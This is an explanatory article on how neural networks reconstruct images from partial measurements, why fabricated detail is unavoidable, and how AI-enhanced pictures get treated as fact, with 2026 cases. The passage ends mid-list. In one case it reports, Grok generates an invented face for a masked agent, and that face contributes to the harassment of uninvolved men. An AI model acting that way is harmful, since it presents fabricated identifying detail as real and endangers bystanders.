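# Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Generated Reconstructions

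## How AI builds complete pictures from partial measurements

Image reconstruction means computing a picture, map or 3D model from incomplete or noisy measurements of a real thing. Hospital scanners, for example, record X-rays or radio signals, which a computer has to turn into an image of the body. Satellites and phone cameras also depend on reconstruction. Older methods filled the gaps in the data with rules that engineers wrote by hand, such as the rule that neighbouring points usually look alike. Neural networks now do much of this work. A network learns the regularities of its subject from a large set of example images and can use them to turn a small amount of data into a sharp, complete picture.

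Some of the detail in an AI-reconstructed picture comes from the sensor and some from the training examples, and a viewer usually cannot tell which is which. This is because of the mathematical form that nearly all these systems share.

### Measurements, scenes and priors

The ground truth is the real state of the scene. In imaging it is a long list of numbers, x, such as the brightness of every small patch of ground. The measurement, y, is what the sensor records. The forward model, f, is the rule by which a true scene produces a measurement, and a real sensor adds some noise, e:

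y = f(x) + e

A measurement y is the result of applying a function f to a scene x. For a camera that is out of focus, f is a blur. For a photograph of a room, f is the projection of three dimensions onto two. Reconstruction is called an "inverse problem" because it goes from y back to x. This is harder than computing y from x because y often contains far fewer numbers than x, so many different scenes lead to the same measurement.

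*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) defines the feasible set of a measurement as groundwork for theorems on when false detail must occur. Given a set of realistic scenes and a limit on the size of the noise, the feasible set of a measurement y contains every realistic scene x for which some noise e within the limit gives f(x) + e = y. If the set has more than one member, the measurement alone is not enough to determine which scene is the true one. The size of the set depends on both the sensor and which scenes count as realistic.

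The choice among the remaining scenes falls to the prior, which is what the system assumes, usually from training data, about which scenes are likely. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the measurement:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

Here p(x) is the prior probability of a scene, and p(y | x) is the probability that this scene would have produced this measurement. Their product, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, is the posterior. In the Bayesian approach, which *Briding Diffusion Posterior Sampling and Monte Carlo methods* (2025) surveys, the solution of an inverse problem is this whole distribution over scenes. A picture shows only one scene, so producing one means discarding most of the distribution, and there is more than one way to do that.

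### One pixel of road

Suppose a helicopter crew wants to land on a road and has only a coarse satellite image of it. One pixel covers four cells of the road, each roughly the size of a vehicle. Brightness runs in whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The forward model averages the brightness of the four cells, there is no noise, and the pixel's value is 100.

More than 8.7 million combinations of four brightness values average exactly 100. Nearly all of them don't look like anything found on a road. Suppose only two are realistic. In one, all four cells are 100 and the road is empty. In the other, a pale vehicle with a brightness of 220 stands in the cell next to a farm gate where vehicles stop, and the other three cells are darker tarmac at 60. These two scenes make up the feasible set.

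The prior comes from the training images. Among those that show a spot like this one with the same average brightness, four in five show the empty road and one in five shows the vehicle. Both scenes would produce a pixel value of exactly 100, so p(y | x) is the same for both and cancels out, leaving a posterior of 80% empty road and 20% vehicle. The measurement ruled out all but about 8.7 million of the roughly 4.3 billion possible combinations of four brightness values, but it did not affect the split between the two realistic scenes. A system trained on images from a busier region would produce a different split for the same pixel.

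Treating a coarse pixel as the plain average of finer ones is a simplification that keeps the arithmetic easy to follow. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Sentinel-2 to 1-m Imagery* that the value of a real 10-metre pixel depends on the satellite's whole imaging process, and does not equal the average of the finer pixels that another satellite records over the same ground.

### An average or a sample

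Many reconstruction networks learn from measurements paired with the true scenes. During training, an optimiser adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its output and the true scene. The estimate with the lowest mean squared error is the posterior mean, which is the average of the possible scenes weighted by their probabilities given the measurement. This is a standard result and appears in *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026).

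On the road, the posterior mean is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 220 = 124 in the vehicle cell, and 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92 in each of the others. The picture shows a faint smudge on an otherwise plain road. This output minimizes the expected squared error, at 768 per cell. A network that always drew the empty road would average 960, because it would be badly wrong one time in five.

The smudge's four cells still average 100, so it agrees with the measurement, but it is not one of the two realistic scenes. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, explain that, in general, an average of valid images need not be a valid image. They demonstrated this by adding noise to pictures made up of 100 small tiles, most of them handwritten digits and some of them blank. The originals were pure black and white, but the estimate with the lowest squared error was a blur. They also computed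 the single most probable original for each noisy picture. This avoids averaging, but blanks increasingly replaced the digits as the noise grew, because the blank tiles are all alike and together are more probable than any individual digit. Choosing the most probable scene for the road would likewise return the empty road every time, even when a vehicle was there.

Generative systems work differently. They draw one scene at random, with the probabilities that the posterior gives, or with an approximation to them. The result is a posterior sample. Diffusion models are currently the most common way to do this. To train one, engineers add noise to real images and have the network predict the noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, each time moving towards images that are more probable. Reconstruction needs a further ingredient to bring in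 the measurement. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse-to-Complete*, use the general formula, which follows from Bayes' rule:

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

The left side is the direction in which to change the image at each step. The first term on the right moves the image towards ones that resemble the training data, and the second moves it towards ones that fit the measurement.

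For the road, a perfect sampler returns a crisp empty road in 80% of runs and a crisp vehicle on darker tarmac in the other 20%. Each picture is realistic and agrees with the pixel, but the expected squared error is 1,536 per cell, double that of the smudge. The crew would most like to know that there is a 20% chance of a vehicle, but neither the smudge nor either crisp picture shows this.

The smudge at least gives a visual hint that something is uncertain. According to *Hallucination Score* (2025), by researchers at the University of Waterloo and Samsung, the older networks blur where several answers are possible, while generative ones can return detail that is sharp and completely wrong. But the hint is weak, because a viewer cannot distinguish a one-in-five chance of a vehicle from a patch of worn tarmac. The hint can also disappear. If the vehicle were equally likely to be in any of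 the four cells, the posterior mean would be 100 in every cell, and a network that minimised squared error perfectly would draw a clean, empty road.

### Where these methods are in use

Super-resolution turns a coarse image into a finer one. Google's Pixel 11 Pro phone does this in two ways, depending on the zoom level. Up to 30×, the camera takes a burst of photos and uses the natural movement of the hand to capture more detail than a single shot can, so the extra detail comes largely from extra measurements. Between 30× and 120×, generative AI rebuilds the image "with new, detail-rich pixels", according to Google's *How Pixel’s AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away*. The previous phone, the Pixel 10 Pro, runs a diffusion model on the device in seconds, according to Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action*.

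AI reconstruction is also widely used on satellite images. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images of large areas of land, but their visible-light pixels are 10 metres wide. Chen and colleagues built a system that outputs 1-metre pixels, so each input pixel becomes 100 output pixels. They trained it on 6,409 pairs of images from the Yangtze River region, each with a Sentinel-2 image and a much finer image of the same place from the Chinese Jilin-1 satellites. Most buildings, narrow roads and field boundaries are too small for Sentinel-2 to resolve, and Chen and colleagues state that this detail has to come from learned priors.

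In medicine, scan reconstruction computes cross-sections of the body from raw signals. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner fills in a table called k-space, in which each entry gives the strength of one pattern of stripes in the image. Filling the whole table takes a long time. Skipping part of it shortens the scan, but the reconstruction software then has to make up for the missing entries. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (Giannakopoulos, Gautham Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that hospitals typically speed scans up by a factor of two with conventional software and four with neural networks. It cites a study of one common type of MRI image in which all of the fourfold reconstructions were good enough for general diagnostic use, compared with 62% at eightfold and 3% at twelvefold.

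In computed tomography (CT), which uses X-rays, the software instead allows a lower dose of radiation. The major manufacturers now sell scanners with such networks built in, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in imaging diagnosis of liver tumors*. Most networks for MRI still learn by minimising error, according to *High-dimensional Embedding Prior for Noisy K-space Domain MRIReconstruction* (2026), although researchers have also adapted diffusion models to the task. A radiologist may therefore see either an average over possible anatomies or a single sample from them.

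Software can also compute a 3D scene from ordinary photographs, if enough of them overlap. One approach is the radiance field, a function that gives the density of every point in space and its colour from every viewing direction. Neural radiance fields (NeRF) store this function in a neural network. Drawing a new view then means stepping along a line of sight for each pixel, which is slow. 3D Gaussian splatting, which dates from 2023, replaces the network with a large number of small coloured blobs. Each blob has a position, a size and shape, an opacity and a colour that can vary with the viewing direction. The method starts from photographs together with the camera positions, which a separate program works out along with a rough cloud of 3D points, and *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (2023) describes how these points become the first blobs. To draw a pixel,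 the computer sorts the blobs by distance and blends them from front to back:

C = Σᵢ cᵢ αᵢ Πⱼ₍ⱼ﹤ᵢ₎ (1 − αⱼ)

C is the colour of the pixel, and cᵢ and αᵢ are the colour and opacity of the i-th blob from the front. If the nearest blob has an opacity of 0.7, it supplies 70% of the pixel's colour and leaves 30% for whatever is behind it. Fitting a scene means adjusting all the blobs until the drawn views match the photographs, which used to take minutes to hours. *The Impact and Outlook of 3D Gaussian Splatting* (Kerbl, 2025) describes newer networks that skip the fitting, including one that produces a scene from two to four photographs in about 0.23 seconds.

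Here the photographs are the measurement and the drawing procedure is the forward model. A corner of the room that appears in no photograph has no measurement. *FixAnything* (Vuong, Ramanan and Narasimhan, 2026) reports that when there are few photographs, Gaussian splatting leaves stray blobs floating in the air, NeRF produces fog, and point clouds have holes. These flaws are ugly, but they show where data is missing.

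Generative cleanup repairs the flaws in a rough reconstruction. Shen and colleagues use it to build a complete room from only six to eight photographs. They first make a rough set of blobs, then tune a diffusion model on the photographs, each paired with a deliberately damaged version of the same view. Their program then plans a path for a virtual camera that covers the whole room and draws the views along it. The diffusion model repairs those views, and the program adjusts the blobs to match. A finished blob's parameters do not record whether its colour came from a photograph or from the diffusion model.

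Vuong and colleagues use a video generator for the repair and give it a list of frames to leave unchanged. When they left one good frame off the list, the generator altered it, and a wet-floor sign disappeared from the scene. They also found that very different starting inputs, even a sparse set of points, led to results of comparable quality after cleanup. This suggests that the generator supplies much of the final picture.

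A video generator can go further and invent all the frames between two given photographs. Maps can also contain wholly generated content. In the summer of 2026, Google Earth briefly offered a tool that generated AI images on top of its satellite imagery, but Google withdrew it after complaints (The Straits Times, *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash*, 2026). Henk van Ess, an online research expert, had used the tool to insert a nuclear reactor that does not exist (Combs, *Google 'rolls back' controversial Google Earth AI feature*, 2026). No measurement of the reactor existed, so the only limit on its appearance was what the generator could make look realistic. Strictly speaking, such an image is not a reconstruction, even though it looks like a satellite photograph and real satellite imagery surrounds it.

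## What counts as fabricated detail, and why some is unavoidable

The nuclear reactor on Google Earth was plainly a fabrication. Reconstructions are harder to judge because they start from a real measurement, and a detail that the measurement doesn't determine may still be true. Researchers call false but realistic detail "hallucination", though their definitions differ.

### Definitions tested on the road

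*HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations by whether they conflict with the measurement. An intrinsic hallucination conflicts with it, meaning that the forward model gives a different result for the reconstruction than for the true scene. An extrinsic hallucination is wrong but produces the same measurement as the true scene.

Suppose the road from the earlier example, recorded as a single pixel of value 100, is really empty. If a program draws a pale vehicle (220) in one of four cells and leaves the tarmac at 100, the cells average 130. This vehicle is an intrinsic hallucination, because the average contradicts the recorded value, and a simple check exposes it. If the program also darkens the tarmac to 60, the cells average 100. This vehicle is an extrinsic hallucination, which is just as false but cannot be detected by comparing the cells with the pixel.

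Kim and colleagues built a program that deliberately plants false structures in brain scans. Inside the altered patches, the mismatch with the measurement was 0.039 for intrinsic hallucinations and 0.003 for extrinsic ones. An ordinary diffusion reconstruction scored 0.006, so the extrinsic hallucinations fitted the data better than the ordinary reconstruction did, although their error against the true image was nearly twice as large. Because the program is designed to produce such a fit, these results show that well-fitting false detail can exist, but not how often such detail occurs in normal use.

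Another definition depends on where the error lies. Bhadra and colleagues, who worked on tomography such as CT, split the error of a reconstruction into two parts, according to the summary by Iagaru and colleagues. One part changes what the sensor would record. The other lies in the null space, which contains every change to a scene that leaves the measurement unchanged. For a pixel that averages four cells, the null space contains all changes to the cells that add up to zero. The vehicle on darkened tarmac is an error of +120 in one cell and −40 in each of the other three, which lies entirely in the null space. The pasted vehicle is an error of +120 in one cell, which splits into +30 in every cell, which changes the pixel, and +90, −30, −30 and −30, which does not.

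This split handles a false object that the measurement only partly contradicts, but computing the null-space part requires the ground truth, as Iagaru and colleagues note. The split also doesn't distinguish invented detail from blur. When an averaging network draws a faint smudge on an empty road, the error is +24 in one cell and −8 in the others. That error is again entirely in the null space, though hardly anyone would take the smudge for a vehicle.

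Vuong and colleagues use a more permissive standard in *FixAnything*, their system for generative cleanup of 3D scenes. They count invention as a failure only when it contradicts the observations. This makes sense for their task, because a corner that no camera photographed has to contain something, and any believable corner will do in a virtual tour. But suppose a vehicle is parked by the farm gate, and a helicopter crew lands on it because the reconstruction showed an empty road. By this standard the reconstruction has no fault, because it agrees exactly with the pixel and nothing else in the data contradicts it.

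All of these definitions handle lucky guesses poorly. Suppose a sampler draws the vehicle and the vehicle is there. The picture matches the scene, so it contains no hallucination of either kind, no null-space error and no contradiction. Yet the sampler had only a one-in-five chance of drawing the vehicle, and it could have produced the same picture if the road had been empty. The vehicle is not fabricated detail, but the measurement supports it no better than it would support a wrong guess. Without the ground truth, we can't check whether a detail is true, but we can check whether the measurement settles it, which it does if every scene in the feasible set contains that detail.

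People also disagree about real cases. Kim and colleagues had two experts mark the hallucinated regions in 50 images, patch by patch. Their agreement was 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The usual minimum for reliable labels is 0.60.

Iagaru and colleagues accept that the notion is fuzzy. They point out that a feature can be too inexact for quantitative analysis and still help a diagnosis. Their own definition, "detail transfer", therefore has an adjustable threshold, η. A method transfers a detail onto a scene if three things hold:

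- The scene with the detail added is itself realistic.
- Over a range of possible noise, the method's outputs stay within η of this false version and at least η away from the true scene.
- For at least one of those noise values, the method returns the false version itself.

The condition on realism excludes the smudge. The "detail" can also be a removal, such as bare tarmac in place of a vehicle.

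### Details that barely affect the measurement

Detail transfer has a precise mathematical cause. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, studied linear forward models, for which y = Ax + e with a fixed matrix A. "Kernel" is another name for the null space of A. Their first theorem compares an image with the same image plus a detail, under three assumptions:

- The detail changes the measurement by at most δ.
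- The method reconstructs the image that has the detail with an error of at most δ.
- The method is stable: when its input changes by some amount, its output changes by at most L times that amount.

Then, for any noise up to δ, the method's reconstruction of the image without the detail lies within (1 + 2L)δ of the image with it. The two measurements differ by at most 2δ, because the detail and the noise each contribute at most δ. A stable method's outputs therefore differ by at most 2Lδ, and adding the original error of δ gives the bound.

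A small change to the road puts numbers on this. Let the vehicle have a brightness of 222 instead of 220, so that the scene with the vehicle averages 100.5 and the empty road 100. The detail now changes the measurement by half a unit, so δ = 0.5. Suppose a method reconstructs the vehicle scene to within half a unit, and its output moves by at most 10 units for each unit of change in the pixel. When the road is empty and the noise is no more than half a unit, its output lies within 21 × 0.5 = 10.5 of the picture with the vehicle. The empty road is about 140 away, so the crew sees a vehicle that isn't there. (Distances here are the square root of the summed squared differences over the four cells.)

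A method can escape this trap only by giving up stability. Another theorem by Gottschling and colleagues covers any continuous method that reconstructs two images to within η, when their measurements differ by no more than η. Around those measurements, the output must change at a rate of at least

(‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / η

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two images. With η = 0.5, a method that gets both the empty road and the vehicle right has to shift its output by about 279 units per unit of change in the pixel. Half a unit of noise is then enough to make a vehicle appear or vanish.

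Gottschling and colleagues also proved that random noise triggers such errors with a probability above zero if every noise value is possible. This result is weak because the probability may be tiny. Their proof that the errors occur with high probability requires noise whose average is shifted slightly from zero in an unfavourable direction.

In a demonstration of detail transfer, a network was trained to reconstruct a brain image, with a Mickey Mouse figure and a thumb inserted, from 20% of k-space. The Mickey Mouse figure lay in the kernel, so it did not change the measurements, while the thumb changed them considerably. Given measurements of the brain without the figure, the trained network drew it anyway. It did not draw the thumb where there was none. The demonstration is artificial, but kernels in practice are large. An MRI image of 256 × 256 pixels has 65,536 unknowns, and a scan that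 records a quarter of k-space leaves a kernel of 49,152 dimensions.

Iagaru and colleagues proved a converse, that false detail can transfer only if it is nearly invisible in the measurement. Their forward model must be continuous but need not be linear, and the added noise must be smaller than some limit ε. They assume that the method is consistent, meaning that its reconstruction, put back through the forward model, reproduces the measurement to within ε. A transferred detail can then change the noiseless measurement by at most 2ε, because the noiseless measurements of the true scene and the false one each lie within ε of the same recorded value. If the noise on the road pixel stays below 1, a consistent method can add only false details that shift the pixel by 2 or less. It could not add a pale vehicle to unchanged tarmac, which would shift the pixel by 30, but it could add one if it also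 darkened the tarmac to compensate.

Iagaru and colleagues tested whether medically important details can be this faint, using brain scans with simulated eightfold acceleration. They took a detail from one scan, kept only the part that lies in the null space, and blended it into another scan, which left the measurement almost unchanged. Blood vessels and a cyst of the pineal gland still looked realistic. When the researchers ran a standard network on the measurements of the altered scans, none of these details appeared in its pictures, so a patient with such a cyst would have received a picture without it. Much of a mass in another scan did affect the measurement, and the part left over in the null space looked quite unlike the original, so no consistent method could have fabricated that mass. The test simulated a scanner with a single receiver coil. Hospital scanners use several coils and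 record more, so they probably miss less.

### A floor and a ceiling for the error

The two realistic scenes for the road differ by 120 in one cell and by 40 in each of the other three, so the distance between them is √(120² + 3 × 40²) ≈ 138.6. Any single picture must therefore be at least half that distance, 69.3, from one of them. Only the midpoint, with 160 in the vehicle cell and 80 elsewhere, is 69.3 from both, and no real road looks like that. A program that outputs one of the realistic scenes is either exactly right or shows false detail of size 138.6.

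The worst-case kernel size generalises this. It is the greatest distance between any two realistic scenes that could have produced the same measurement. Iagaru and colleagues cite an earlier proof that every method has a worst-case error of at least half this distance. They add an upper bound for methods that are consistent and produce only realistic outputs. For these methods, neither the error nor any transferred detail can exceed the worst-case kernel size. For the road pixel, the lower bound is 69.3 and the upper bound is 138.6.

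The ceiling might be too low if the list of realistic scenes is incomplete, for example if a road with a white tarpaulin on it could also produce a value of 100 but the ceiling was computed from only the other two kinds of scene. Iagaru and colleagues also give algorithms for estimating these distances from example images. In their test on 1,686 pairs of brain MRI images, the estimated distance did not work as a ceiling because the examples did not cover all realistic brains. The floor was more reliable. The network seldom reached it, but its worst-case errors were of the same order of magnitude. On small patches of Sentinel-2 imagery, a diffusion model's errors were close to the floor, which suggests that its outputs fell near the middle of the possible patches instead of matching a particular one.

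Their most striking theorem, that transferring small details is inevitable, concerns methods whose outputs are always realistic. Take a measurement whose feasible set has more than one member, and a threshold η below half the greatest distance within the set. The method will transfer a false detail onto at least one of the feasible scenes if either of these conditions holds:

- It is too stable: for every noise value within the limit, its outputs stay within η of one picture.
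- It is consistent but too concentrated: its outputs for this measurement differ from one another by no more than η.

A program that returns one realistic, consistent picture per measurement always meets the condition on concentration, because a single picture has no spread. If it shows the road empty, it is wrong when the vehicle is there, and if it shows the vehicle, it is wrong when the road is empty. "Small" means small compared with the feasible set, which in this example allows a false detail the size of a vehicle. The condition on stability also undermines the common remedy of adding noise to the training measurements to make a network less sensitive. Iagaru and colleagues conclude that this does not protect against hallucination. It also tends to reduce accuracy. Gottschling and colleagues compared three networks trained on clean, slightly noisy and very noisy measurements. The network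 trained on clean data was the most accurate and the least stable, and the one trained on very noisy data was the least accurate and the most stable.

The theorem guarantees that a bad scene exists, but not that it is common. A vehicle might stand by the gate one time in five or one time in a million. The theorem also does not apply to the smudge, because it is not realistic, or to a program that returns both the empty road and the vehicle, because its outputs are 138.6 apart. The limit therefore applies to committing to an answer, so a display that keeps the alternatives open is exempt.

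### The price of realism

If the smudge avoids fabricated detail, engineers could simply prefer it. The trouble is that people want pictures that look real, and realism raises the error. Blau and Michaeli made this exact. They measured realism by an imaginary test in which an observer sees a picture, either a real one or an algorithm's output with equal chances, and guesses which it is. The best possible success rate is

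½ + ½ · d(p_X, p_X̂)

where d is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of pictures. A rate of 50% means that nobody can tell the algorithm's pictures from real ones. They then asked how much realism an algorithm can reach if its average error must stay below a given level. They proved that, whenever the measurement leaves the scene uncertain, there is a region of low error and high realism that no algorithm can enter. At its edge, an algorithm can improve one only by giving up some of the other. The result holds for any measure of error, so a cleverer error score does not remove the conflict.

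For the road, the trade looks like this, with the squared errors summed over the four cells instead of given per cell:

| What the program returns | Expected squared error | Best success rate at spotting its pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean (the smudge) | 3,072 | 100% |
| Empty road every time | 3,840 | 60% |
| Posterior sample | 6,144 | 50% |

An observer can always recognise the smudge because no real road looks like it. A program that always draws an empty road can be detected only because it never shows a vehicle. The sampler's images can't be told apart from real ones, but their average squared error is double that of the smudge. The true scene lies at an average squared distance of 3,072 from the posterior mean, and the sample, drawn independently from the same distribution, adds the same amount again. Perfect realism never requires more than double the minimum squared error,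 a bound engineers call the 3-decibel limit.

Realism also trades off against file size. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how Blau and Michaeli added a realism requirement to Claude Shannon's formula for the smallest error possible with a given number of bits.

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, carried the argument over from error to uncertainty. They measured uncertainty by the entropy power of the error, a figure for how widely the errors scatter. For bell-shaped errors in one dimension it equals the variance. The inherent uncertainty of a problem is the entropy power of the true scene once the measurement is known, and no method can get below it. Cohen and colleagues proved that the least achievable uncertainty is at least m(P) times this amount, where

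m(P) = 2e^(2P/d) − √((2e^(2P/d) − 1)² − 1)

Here d is the number of dimensions, such as the number of pixels, and P is the distance from perfect realism, measured by the Rényi divergence of order one half. When realism is perfect, P is 0 and the multiplier is 2. As P grows, the multiplier falls towards 1, but it falls more slowly when there are more dimensions. At P = 1, it is 1.04 in one dimension and 1.75 in a hundred, so in a large image the multiplier is close to 2 even for a method that falls somewhat short of perfect realism.

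The theorem requires no assumption about what the images look like, but its formula is specific to that measure of realism, and Cohen and colleagues only conjecture that other measures behave similarly. The theorem also doesn't constrain the road example, because entropy power is zero when only a few separate scenes are possible. The squared error doubles there because of the simpler argument above.

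Cohen and colleagues also compared existing methods, from older error-minimising networks to diffusion models, on fourfold super-resolution and on filling in missing parts of images. No method combined high visual quality with low uncertainty. Entropy is very hard to estimate for whole images, so they used an upper bound computed from the spread of the errors. Their experiments therefore support the link between realism and more widely spread errors, but they did not count false objects.

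Images with fabricated detail can still get good quality scores. Kim and colleagues found that three common scores rated images with false structures above correct but slightly blurred ones. Two of these scores compare pixels or local structure, and the third compares features inside a neural network.

A clinical MRI study also found that reconstructions could look good and still contain new errors. Hakim and colleagues evaluated Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial neural-network reconstruction product, on accelerated scans. According to Iagaru and colleagues, who quote the results, image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and in 95.7% of sequences it was as good as or better than with the standard scan. Yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artifacts, and in 27.3% artifacts were more pronounced. The hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were harder to make out. In two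 patients, the accelerated images had less noise and looked slightly better overall, but showed marks in the temporal lobes that a radiologist could have mistaken for disease. Other images from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D ones, confirmed that there were no lesions.

The 84.8% refers to artifacts, which include any distortion, even many that no radiologist would mistake for anatomy, so it is not a rate of fabricated detail or of wrong diagnoses. The accelerated scans also recorded less data as well as passing through the network, so the comparison does not separate the two effects. The study does show that a good overall impression of an image is little evidence that its details are right.

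### What more measurements and better priors can do

Engineers can shrink the problem by measuring more and by training on better data. The road example shows how much each helps.

Suppose a second sensor measures the average of just two cells, the one by the gate and one neighbour. It reads 100 if the road is empty and 140 if the vehicle is there. The feasible set now contains only one scene, so a consistent method can no longer invent or erase the vehicle. This holds as long as the noise on the new reading stays below 20. If the noise can reach 20, some readings fit both scenes again.

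Iagaru and colleagues saw this effect when they trained networks to enlarge small images of handwritten digits. They excluded the digits 1, 3 and 4 from the training set. The network given noiseless measurements made no false digits in 100 test images and even reconstructed the digits it had never trained on, so precise measurements made up for a gap in the prior. Networks given slightly noisy measurements did produce false digits, and more of them as the noise grew. One network turned a 4 into a 9.

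Some questions take more measurement to settle than others. In another test, Iagaru and colleagues looked at satellite images that software upscales from 10-metre to 2.5-metre pixels. A group of houses left a strong enough trace in the coarse image that a consistent method could not erase them. The same image lacked the detail to show whether certain buildings were in good repair. Finer measurements would show that too, but in a hospital they require more scan time or radiation, and nobody can go back and take finer satellite measurements of a road as it was last week.

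A better prior reduces the average error. If more suitable training images showed that the vehicle is present one time in twenty instead of one in five, the expected squared error of the posterior mean would drop from 3,072 to 912, and that of a sample from 6,144 to 1,824. But the two scenes would still lie 138.6 apart, so any single picture would still be at least 69.3 from one of them. A prior lowers this floor only by ruling a scene out altogether. That is fine if the exclusion is correct, for example because a locked barrier keeps vehicles off the road, but if it is wrong, the program will never draw the vehicle, and the computed floor and ceiling will both fall to zero even though the vehicle is there.

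Good results on test images do not show that a prior is complete. Gottschling and colleagues proved that for any stable method with a small error on a finite set of images, there are infinitely many larger classes that contain this set and on which the method transfers a false detail to nearly every other image in the class. They constructed these classes for the proof, which does not establish whether real brain scans form one. They also proved that an algorithm given such a class can keep the error small on every image in it by choosing a suitable network for each measurement. This guarantee assumes noiseless measurements, in which even a tiny difference can distinguish two images. Older methods that assume an image consists of a few simple building blocks also generally avoid detail transfer, provided that the measurements suit that assumption. Neither approach can separate two very different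 images that produce exactly the same measurement. This happens in the road example, where an empty road and a road with a vehicle are both ordinary sights and both give a pixel value of 100.

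## How a reconstruction comes to be treated as ground truth

People treat a reconstruction as ground truth when they act on it without allowing for the chance that its detail is invented. In the road example from the earlier sections, a single coarse pixel leaves a 20% chance that a vehicle is standing by the gate. A helicopter crew that sees a crisp picture of an empty road and lands there without checking has treated the picture as ground truth, while a crew that flies over the spot first has not, although both may think the road is probably clear. Even if the first crew lands safely, as it would four times in five, it has ignored a risk that the measurement could not rule out.

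Treating a reconstruction as ground truth is a different mistake from falling for a deliberate fake. After a minor earthquake in England in December 2025, a social media account posted an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, the track operator, stopped trains until it could inspect the bridge, and 32 services ran late (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*). No camera had recorded the damage, so nothing in the picture was worth keeping, and analysts can discard a forged satellite image for the same reason. An enhanced photograph, by contrast, usually comes from someone who wanted a clearer view and believes the result. Much of it may also be right, so discarding it loses real information, while keeping it means accepting the invented parts.

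### Four pictures from 2026

On 24 January 2026, federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse. A bystander's video of the shooting is blurry at the crucial moment. Someone put a frame of it through an AI enhancement tool, and the sharper version spread across social media. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) compares the two. The general shapes match, but in the enhanced version a kneeling agent has no head and no visible hands, a leg runs into a gun on the ground, and the bottom of a boot has become something like a jagged rock. Senator Dick Durbin displayed this version in a speech on the US Senate floor. After users on X complained, his office said staff had not realised that the image "had been slightly edited", according to AFP's *'Misrepresent reality'* (2026). Some people had already concluded from the enhanced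 image that the object in Pretti's right hand was a weapon, but the verified footage shows a phone.

The second picture also came from Minneapolis, where a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good on 7 January. The agent's face stays covered throughout the bystander video. Users on X uploaded frames from it and asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to remove the mask. A mask removes the lower half of a face from the measurement, so the feasible set contains every face that could fit underneath. Grok generated a face anyway, and the pictures that circulated were inconsistent with each other. Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, found the man smiling in one and holding his phone with both hands in another.

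The invented face spread together with a name, Steve Grove. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) could not establish where the name came from, so it is unclear whether someone matched the face to a real person or attached a rumour to it. At least two men called Grove became targets, the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune and a gun shop owner in Missouri. The shop owner had never been to Minnesota, but he does resemble the generated face, Tuquero notes. Strangers attacked his Facebook page, and Meta removed his personal account and rejected his appeal. Journalists later identified the agent as someone else, whose face did not match the picture, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti's killing is the latest altered photo* (2026).

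The third picture was a wind forecast map for Camas Prairie, Idaho, posted by the National Weather Service's office in Missoula. It gave "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and showed that "Whata Bod", to the south, would avoid them. Neither place exists. Mellen reported in the Washington Post (*'Whata Bod'*) that the office had used AI to draw the base map, the layer of towns and boundaries under the forecast. The map was not strictly a reconstruction, because the names were not based on any measurement, even though accurate maps of Idaho are easy to find. The office relied on the map enough to publish it, and deleted the post on the day the newspaper asked about it. A spokeswoman said that the map had "inadvertently displayed illegible city names", but the names were legible, which is why people could see that they were wrong.

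In September, police in Auckland posted a photograph of an officer and three music-shop workers with a recovered stolen bass guitar. The caption described a Fender worth 4,299 New Zealand dollars, but the instrument in the picture carried the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand. Commenters mocked the police and valued it at $600. The shop's manager then explained that the bass was a Fender. It had looked "too blurry" in the original photograph, so a member of the police staff had used AI to sharpen it, and the tool had added the logo. These details come from News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), an AI-written article that relays reporting by the broadcaster RNZ. The headline of the Otago Daily Times' *Cops admit using AI on pic posted to their Facebook* confirms the police admission. The commenters treated the altered picture as ground truth and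 believed its invented logo over the correct caption.

Three of these pictures had visible flaws: a missing head, absurd town names, and a logo that did not fit the caption. Even so, the senator's staff did not notice the missing head. People can also notice a flaw and explain it away. In 2025 an officer in Westbrook, Maine, asked ChatGPT to add a police badge to a photograph of seized drugs, according to The Star's *US police say they mistakenly posted AI-generated drug seizure photo on Facebook* (2025). The edited image had nonsense text on the packaging. Police1 reported that when the public complained, the department's leaders assumed the real packets carried gibberish, as drug packaging often does. The original photograph showed English text, and ChatGPT had also removed some items.

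Grok's unmasked agent had an ordinary face with no obvious flaw, and only outside information showed that it was the wrong one. The missing head was a good reason to distrust the enhanced picture, but only the verified footage settled what Pretti was holding. Iagaru and colleagues could not tell from a coarse satellite image whether buildings were in good repair. Whichever condition the software draws will look plausible, so checking it also requires outside information. The cases that reach the news are the ones where somebody noticed the error, so news coverage gives little indication of how many pictures with plausible errors are in use.

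### Sharpness as a sign of good data

One explanation for why people trust such pictures starts from the way pictures used to fail. It rests on three premises:

1. Poor data used to produce poor-looking pictures, so a sharp picture was a sign of good data.
2. Generative systems return sharp pictures whether the data are good or poor.
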